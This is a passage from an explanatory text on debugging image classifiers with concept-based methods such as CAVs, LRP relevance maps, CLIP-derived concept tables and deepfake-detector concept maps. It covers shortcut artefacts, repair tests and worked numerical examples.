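7. Look for the same fault in the rest of the dataset.

Step 2 does not need many examples. De Santis and colleagues made CAVs for stripes and church steeples from random subsets of their example images. With 30 images instead of the original 120 or 75, the average attribution over 50 test photos changed by less than 0.01, and even five images gave a rough estimate.

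Step 5 needs both labels because a concept can support the right and wrong answers equally. In a photo of a church interior, for instance, arches were about as important for the labels "vault" and "altar" as for "church", so they don't explain why the network chose one label over the others.

The same applies to removal. What matters is the change in the gap between the two raw scores:

$$\Delta = \big[h_{\text{dalmatian}}(A) - h_{\text{ox}}(A)\big] - \big[h_{\text{dalmatian}}(A') - h_{\text{ox}}(A')\big]$$

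A is the original activations, and A′ is the activations without spots. Suppose the scores are 12 for "dalmatian" and 9 for "ox", and removing the spots lowers them to 8 and 8.5. The gap changes by 3.5, and the network's label becomes "ox" unless a third label scores higher. But if both scores fall by 4, the gap stays at 3 and the label stays the same, even though the spots contributed a lot to the "dalmatian" score.

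De Santis and colleagues don't report a removal test for the ox photo. Their explanation is plausible, but an attribution of more than half doesn't show that the network would have predicted "ox" without the spots.

An engineer could remove the spots by repainting the coat or by subtracting the CAV's direction from the activations. Repainting can leave visible traces, and subtraction removes everything the CAV represents, which may include more than spots. If both methods change the label, the evidence that the network relies on the spots is much stronger than from either alone.

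For step 7, suppose the dataset has 40 spotted oxen and 160 plain ones. If the network labels 12 of the spotted oxen "dalmatian" (30%) but only one of the plain ones (0.6%), the fault is systematic. If the rates are similar, the spots in the original photo were probably not the main cause. De Santis and colleagues found a high average attribution for spots in photos of dalmatians and suggest that the network may rely on spots too much. This is weaker evidence, because dalmatians do have spots and a sound classifier could use them too.

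The networks mislabelled the cucumber photos that De Santis and colleagues tagged with a "T" because they had learnt to associate the tag with taxis. Removing the tag would confirm this cause, but it would not always correct the label. If an engineer erased the tag, the network trained only on tagged photos would label the photo "zebra", not "cucumber", which would show that this network had also hardly learnt to recognise cucumbers.

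### What each combination of answers suggests

Detection, location and removal each have a yes-or-no result. In the table, "right place" means the strongest response in the concept map lies on the concept. This can be true even when the network's concept score is below the threshold, because evidence against the concept elsewhere in the photo lowers the total. "Used" means changing the concept changes the gap between the wrong label and the right one.

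| Detected | Right place | Used | Likely fault | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The network gives the concept too much weight, as with spots on an ox | The CAV also represents something else in the same place, such as short hair |
| Yes | Yes | No | The fault lies with another concept, or later layers ignore this one | Another concept backs this one up, so removing one changes little |
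| Yes | No | Yes | The network uses a shortcut, such as grass for "horse" | The position carries information from elsewhere in the photo |
| Yes | No | No | The CAV represents the wrong thing, and the mistake has another cause | The map is too coarse to show the place |
| No | Yes | Yes | The network registers the concept too weakly, perhaps because the object is small | The threshold is too high |
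| No | Yes | No | The network registers the concept faintly and makes no use of it | The removal took out too little |
| No | No | Yes | Something that resembles the concept affects the label | The edit produced activations unlike those of any real photo |
| No | No | No | The network missed the concept, if the photo contains it | The layer encodes it in another form, or the CAV's examples were too different |

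When a photo doesn't contain the concept, there is nothing to locate or remove, so the engineer should test the concept's effect by adding it. For example, adding a "C" tag to an untagged cucumber would show that the zebra label depended on the absence of tags.

The table helps to choose the next test but doesn't give a diagnosis, because the same three answers can come from a fault in the network or in the CAV. Repairing the network would be a mistake if the CAV is at fault.

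### Artefacts behind correct answers

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic but was actually reading his examiner's body language. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) looked for classifiers that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. Such faults are harder to notice than the mislabelled ox because the classifier's answers are correct.

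They started without named concepts, using LRP to make a heatmap for each photo in a class. They grouped similar heatmaps into clusters and ranked the ImageNet classes by how clearly their clusters separated. A class with an isolated cluster might contain photos that the network classifies in an unusual way.

To check the ranking, they inspected the 20 highest-ranked classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones by hand. The ranking agreed well with their judgements among the 20 highest, but did hardly better than chance in the other two groups. A low rank therefore doesn't mean that a class is free of artefacts.

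The clusters revealed watermarks on photos of cartons and garbage trucks, grey borders around mountain bikes, and mannequin heads above stoles. People still had to judge each cluster. For "swimming trunks", the most distinct cluster contained good examples, while the suspicious one, which showed men's bare upper bodies, ranked third out of 32.

Once people had recognised what a cluster's photos had in common, they could use those photos as examples for a CAV. Anders and colleagues trained a linear SVM to separate photos of stoles with mannequin heads from photos of stoles without heads. Both sets show stoles, so the vector should mostly represent the head.

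In one of two checks on the vectors, they added the CAV to the activations of photos from 100 classes. They divided each photo's scores by the largest absolute score. In an early layer of VGG16, adding the mannequin CAV lowered the average score for the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the score for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. The vector therefore pushed the network towards "stole", but a vector for draped fabric might do the same.

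The other check used LRP to trace the CAV's own score back to the pixels, which gives a concept map. In the early layer, the map highlighted both the head and the stole, while in a later layer it highlighted almost only the head. For laptops that all had the same computer-drawn lid, the earlier layer gave the clearer map, so a layer that works well for one artefact can work poorly for another.

### Suppressing an artefact, and testing the repair

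To suppress an artefact without retraining, Anders and colleagues set its direction to a fixed value in every input:

$$A' = A - \big(v\cdot A - v\cdot \bar z\big)\,v$$

The vector v has length 1, and $\bar z$ is the mean activation of photos without the artefact. Suppose v = (0.8, −0.6), A = (4, 3) and v·$\bar z$ = −0.6. Then v·A = 1.4, which is 2 more than v·$\bar z$, so A′ = (4, 3) − 2 · (0.8, −0.6) = (2.4, 4.2). The dot product of A′ with v is −0.6, the same as the mean for photos without the artefact.

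On the photos to which they had added the mannequin CAV, this correction brought the scores back to 0.87 for the right class and 0.11 for "stole". But the correction removed the same vector they had just added, and it would cancel any vector in this way, whether or not that vector represented a mannequin. The more useful finding is that the correction did little harm to unaltered photos, changing their average scores by no more than 0.03.

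Another artefact was the rounded corners of some photos of stoles. All of these photos showed the same person in the same blue stole. In a later layer, the correction reduced the relevance of the stole and raised that of the corners, the opposite of the aim. More photos of this kind would not have helped, because the corners and the stole always appeared together in them.

Tests with artefacts in the actual input are more convincing. Anders and colleagues trained a network to recognise white handwritten digits, but coloured 20% of the examples of one digit. They repeated this for each of the ten digits. The networks were about 99% accurate on realistic test data, but some fell to about 10% when every test digit had the same colour as the artefact. The researchers then continued training with 20% of the examples of every digit coloured, so that the colour no longer predicted the class. Afterwards,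 the networks were almost as accurate on coloured digits as on the realistic data.

On ImageNet, the same kind of retraining had mixed results. The researchers pasted each artefact into all the test photos and compared the retrained network with one that had the same amount of extra training on unaltered photos. Retraining clearly helped with a watermark of Chinese characters and with a jigsaw pattern, where accuracy recovered to about 50%. It helped slightly with mannequin heads.

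In the test, the garbage truck watermark hardly affected either network, although the heatmaps had made it look important. A feature can have high relevance in photos of garbage trucks without being strong enough to make a network classify other photos as garbage trucks.

Accuracy on the ordinary test set can't replace these tests. If the test photos of cartons have the same watermark as the training photos, a successful repair may lower accuracy, because the network no longer uses the watermark, which helped it identify cartons.

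### A strong activation is not evidence of use

Activations alone can also fail to reveal a shortcut. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on 25% of the aeroplanes in a training set, then searched the activations for outliers. The search found the patched aeroplanes hardly better than chance. It easily found patched photos of other objects that they had deliberately mislabelled as aeroplanes, because the patch was the only evidence for that label.

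Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues make a related objection to activation maps in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. They studied networks that find and outline objects. When such a network detects a horse, its most active channels may respond to the rider, or to something irrelevant to the detection. A pixel heatmap isn't much better, because it often resembles the outline the network has already drawn.

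Their answer is to follow the score for one detected object back through the network with LRP. If unit j has relevance $R_j$, each unit i that feeds it receives a share in proportion to its input $z_{ij}$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_m z_{mj}}\,R_j$$

Suppose three channels feed the score for "frisbee". The channel for round discs has an activation of 2 and a weight of 2, the one for dogs has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.2, and the one for water has an activation of 8 and a weight of 0. Multiplying activation by weight gives contributions of 4, 1 and 0. These add up to the score of 5, so they are also the channels' relevances. The water channel is the most active but contributes nothing. To locate the dog channel's contribution, Dreyer and colleagues propagate only that channel's relevance back to the input, which gives a map of the pixels behind it.

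They tested this by setting channels to zero in four networks. Each network's score fell faster when they started with the most relevant channels than when they started with the most active ones. Ranking channels by gradients or Grad-CAM, which like LRP are connected to the output, also beat ranking by activation in all four networks, so the advantage isn't unique to LRP. In one network, Grad-CAM beat every version of LRP.

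To find channels that represent an object's surroundings, they computed a context score:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_{i,j}(1-m_{ij}^{(n)})\,\max(0, R_{ij,k}^{(n)})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(0, R_{ij,k}^{(n)})}$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is 1 inside the object's box or outline and 0 outside it, and $R_{ij,k}$ is the relevance at position $(i,j)$ in channel k's map. If a map's positive relevance adds up to 10, with 7 outside the object, the score for that image is 0.7. This score is the reverse of the segmentation score for CAVs, and it uses relevance instead of the evidence for a concept.

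Dreyer and colleagues then altered the backgrounds and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. Their relevance-based context scores correlated with this sensitivity at 0.69, compared with 0.65 for activation-based scores. The activation-based scores ranked the channels almost as well but greatly overestimated their dependence on the background, with a typical error of 36 to 48 percentage points, compared with 16 to 20 for the relevance-based scores.

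A high context score led them to a frisbee detector that relied on dogs. When they removed the dog from a photo and filled the gap with plausible background, the network no longer found the frisbee. When they instead set the dog channels to zero, the frisbee score fell by about 6% in photos with a dog and hardly changed in photos without one. The two tests agree, which is good evidence that the network used the dog. But the 6% drop suggests the effect is usually modest, and a missed frisbee in one edited photo doesn't show how often the dog determines the outcome.

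The result was similar for surfboards. In the training data, 97% of photos with a surfboard also had a person, while only 5% of photos with a person had a surfboard. Removing the person channels affected surfboard detections more than removing the surfboard channels affected person detections. In some photos, zeroing three background channels made the network miss the surfboard.

These tests confirm that the network relies on a concept, but they don't remove that reliance. Whether removing it would help depends on the task. People in an image can help a network recognize a surfboard, but a network that relies on them may miss a surfboard floating alone. The concepts tested here are single channels that people named by looking at examples, not CAVs. Dreyer and colleagues say their method could be extended to directions, which would allow the same test for a concept the engineer has chosen.

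### Concept tables from a vision-language model

Collecting examples for every candidate concept takes time. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make concept vectors from text instead. The researchers used CLIP, which represents images and captions in a shared space. For each concept, such as "metallic", they averaged CLIP's representations of several captions about it. They also learnt a linear map, with an offset, from the activations of the network they were debugging to CLIP's space. They could then compare the network's activations on any photo with any concept they could describe.

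The network was a ResNet18 that sorts photos into ten classes, including truck, cat and ship. For each photo, Hu and colleagues compared 18 concepts in pairs. They recorded, for example, whether the photo's activations were more similar to "metallic" than to "ears".

The resulting "semantic heatmaps" are tables of concept statistics rather than maps of the image. Each has 18 × 18 = 324 cells, and a cell gives the share of photos in which one concept outranks another. If "metallic" outranks "ears" in 95% of correctly labelled trucks but only 40% of mislabelled ones, the 55-point difference suggests a concept to investigate. The table doesn't show where the metal is. It also doesn't show whether any metal is present, because one concept can outrank another when both are absent.

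The tables are useful for comparing groups of mistakes. To decide which part of the network caused a mistake, Hu and colleagues split the network into an encoder, which produces the final activations, and a head, which turns them into a label. For photos that CLIP itself labels correctly, they pass the network's mapped activations to CLIP's classifier. If the classifier gives the wrong label, they attribute the mistake to the encoder. If it gives the right one, the activations seem to contain enough information, so they attribute the mistake to the head.

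In the ox example, if CLIP's classifier predicts "ox" from the activations, the encoder has kept the evidence for the right answer, and the head may be giving spots too much weight. Retraining the head might then be enough. But if the map between the two networks loses the evidence for "ox", the fault will appear to be in the encoder.

By this rule, about 40% of ordinary mistakes came from the encoder and 60% from the head. For adversarial inputs, which people alter slightly to cause a mistake, the encoder's share was 90%. Hu and colleagues left retraining and repair to future work, so these percentages don't show that fixing the blamed part would correct the mistakes.

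They also used the tables to flag suspect inputs while the network was running. They compared each new photo's table with summary tables for correct and incorrect predictions, and flagged the photo if its table was closer to those for incorrect predictions. The method was about 80% accurate for both ordinary mistakes and adversarial inputs.

How useful the monitor is depends on how often the network is wrong. Suppose it flags 80% of mistakes and 20% of correct predictions, and the network makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 photos. The monitor then flags 40 mistakes and 190 correct predictions, so only 17% of its warnings are justified. That may be acceptable if a person can quickly check each flagged photo, but not if every warning stops a vehicle.

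### Mistakes that depend on several concepts

In 2022, Abid and colleagues explained a network's mistakes by identifying which changes to concepts would correct them. Sometimes no single change is enough. Suppose a network labels a car "taxi" if it finds either yellow paint or a roof sign, and a car has both. Removing only one leaves the label unchanged, so the network seems to use neither until the engineer removes both.

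Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, therefore search for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a smallest set that preserves the label when they erase all the other concepts. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set that changes the label when they erase it. For the taxi, "yellow paint" and "roof sign" are each an abductive explanation, and the two together are the only contrastive one.

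Twenty concepts can form about a million possible sets. Canizales and colleagues reduce the work by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original label, which lets them test a set with a single pass through the network. The assumption excludes cases where a restored concept is evidence against the label, as horns should be for "dalmatian".

In one example, "harbour" alone was sufficient for the label "ship" in some photos, and "forest" was sufficient for "deer". Both concepts describe the surroundings, so they are good candidates for shortcuts. The method can also identify concepts whose erasure corrects the label of a mislabelled photo. Erasing them changes the activations for that photo but not the network itself. Erasing one concept may also alter others, so the set with the fewest concepts may not be the one that alters the fewest.

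### Presence and contribution in a deepfake detector

A detector of manipulated faces should be able to show what made a face look fake, particularly if someone wants to use its result in court. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) examined an existing detector using separate maps to show where a concept was present and how it contributed to the detector's output.

Their method finds the concepts itself, 16 in this case, and learns two vectors for each. The decoding vector $w_c$ detects concept c at a position p when

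$$w_c\cdot z_p - b_c > 0$$

where $z_p$ holds the activations at that position and $b_c$ is a threshold. The encoding vector $s_c$ is the direction in which the concept changes the activations. A single CAV often has to do both jobs.

The presence map marks every position where a concept is above its threshold. To make the contribution map, the method compares the network's score with its score for artificial activations at which every concept is exactly at its threshold, then divides the difference among concepts and positions. Several concepts were present in many faces but had almost no effect on the network's output, so a presence map alone would have wrongly suggested that they influenced it.

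To test the concepts, Vanian and colleagues split each photo's activations into a neutral base B and the amounts u of the 16 concepts. They then combined the base of one photo with the concept amounts of another:

$$z_{\text{new}} = B_{\text{source}} + \sum_c u_{c,\text{target}}\,s_c$$

The detector classified the combination the same way as the photo that supplied the concepts in 87.34% of cases. If real and fake classifications were equally common and the concepts had no effect, about half would match. The concept amounts therefore contain most of the information the detector uses to classify an image.

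The researchers also edited the concepts in photos that the detector had misclassified, and corrected 99.8% of the errors. They had to know the right label to choose the edits, and because there were only two labels, any large enough change in the right direction would produce the correct one. They had also considered the success of these corrections when choosing the number of concepts. The experiment shows that the concepts can control the detector's classification, but not that the detector would do better on new photos.

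It also doesn't confirm the concepts' names. Vanian and colleagues named them partly by their overlap with regions of the face, and that overlap was often small, with an IoU of 0.19 between one concept and the nose and 0.07 between another and the lower lip. Knowing that the detector reacted to the mouth also doesn't tell an investigator whether the cause was a blurred edge, strange teeth or just an unusual smile.

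### Do people debug better with concepts?

These experiments measure how a network's output changes when researchers edit an image, change the activations or continue training. They don't compare people who debug with concepts to people who debug without them. In the closest test to this, De Santis and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether an object or a tag mattered more to a network. GPT-5 chose between two named concepts, one of which was always the right answer, whereas an engineer investigating a mislabelled ox has to think of the concept "spotted" before testing it.

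A direct test would be to give engineers networks with planted faults, such as a watermark on one class. One group would get heatmaps, another would get concept maps and contributions, and a third would get only the photos and labels. The test should measure how many faults the engineers find, how many sound features they wrongly blame, and whether their repairs work on new photos. Wrongly blaming a feature matters as much as finding a fault, because a concept's name can make a mistaken explanation sound convincing.
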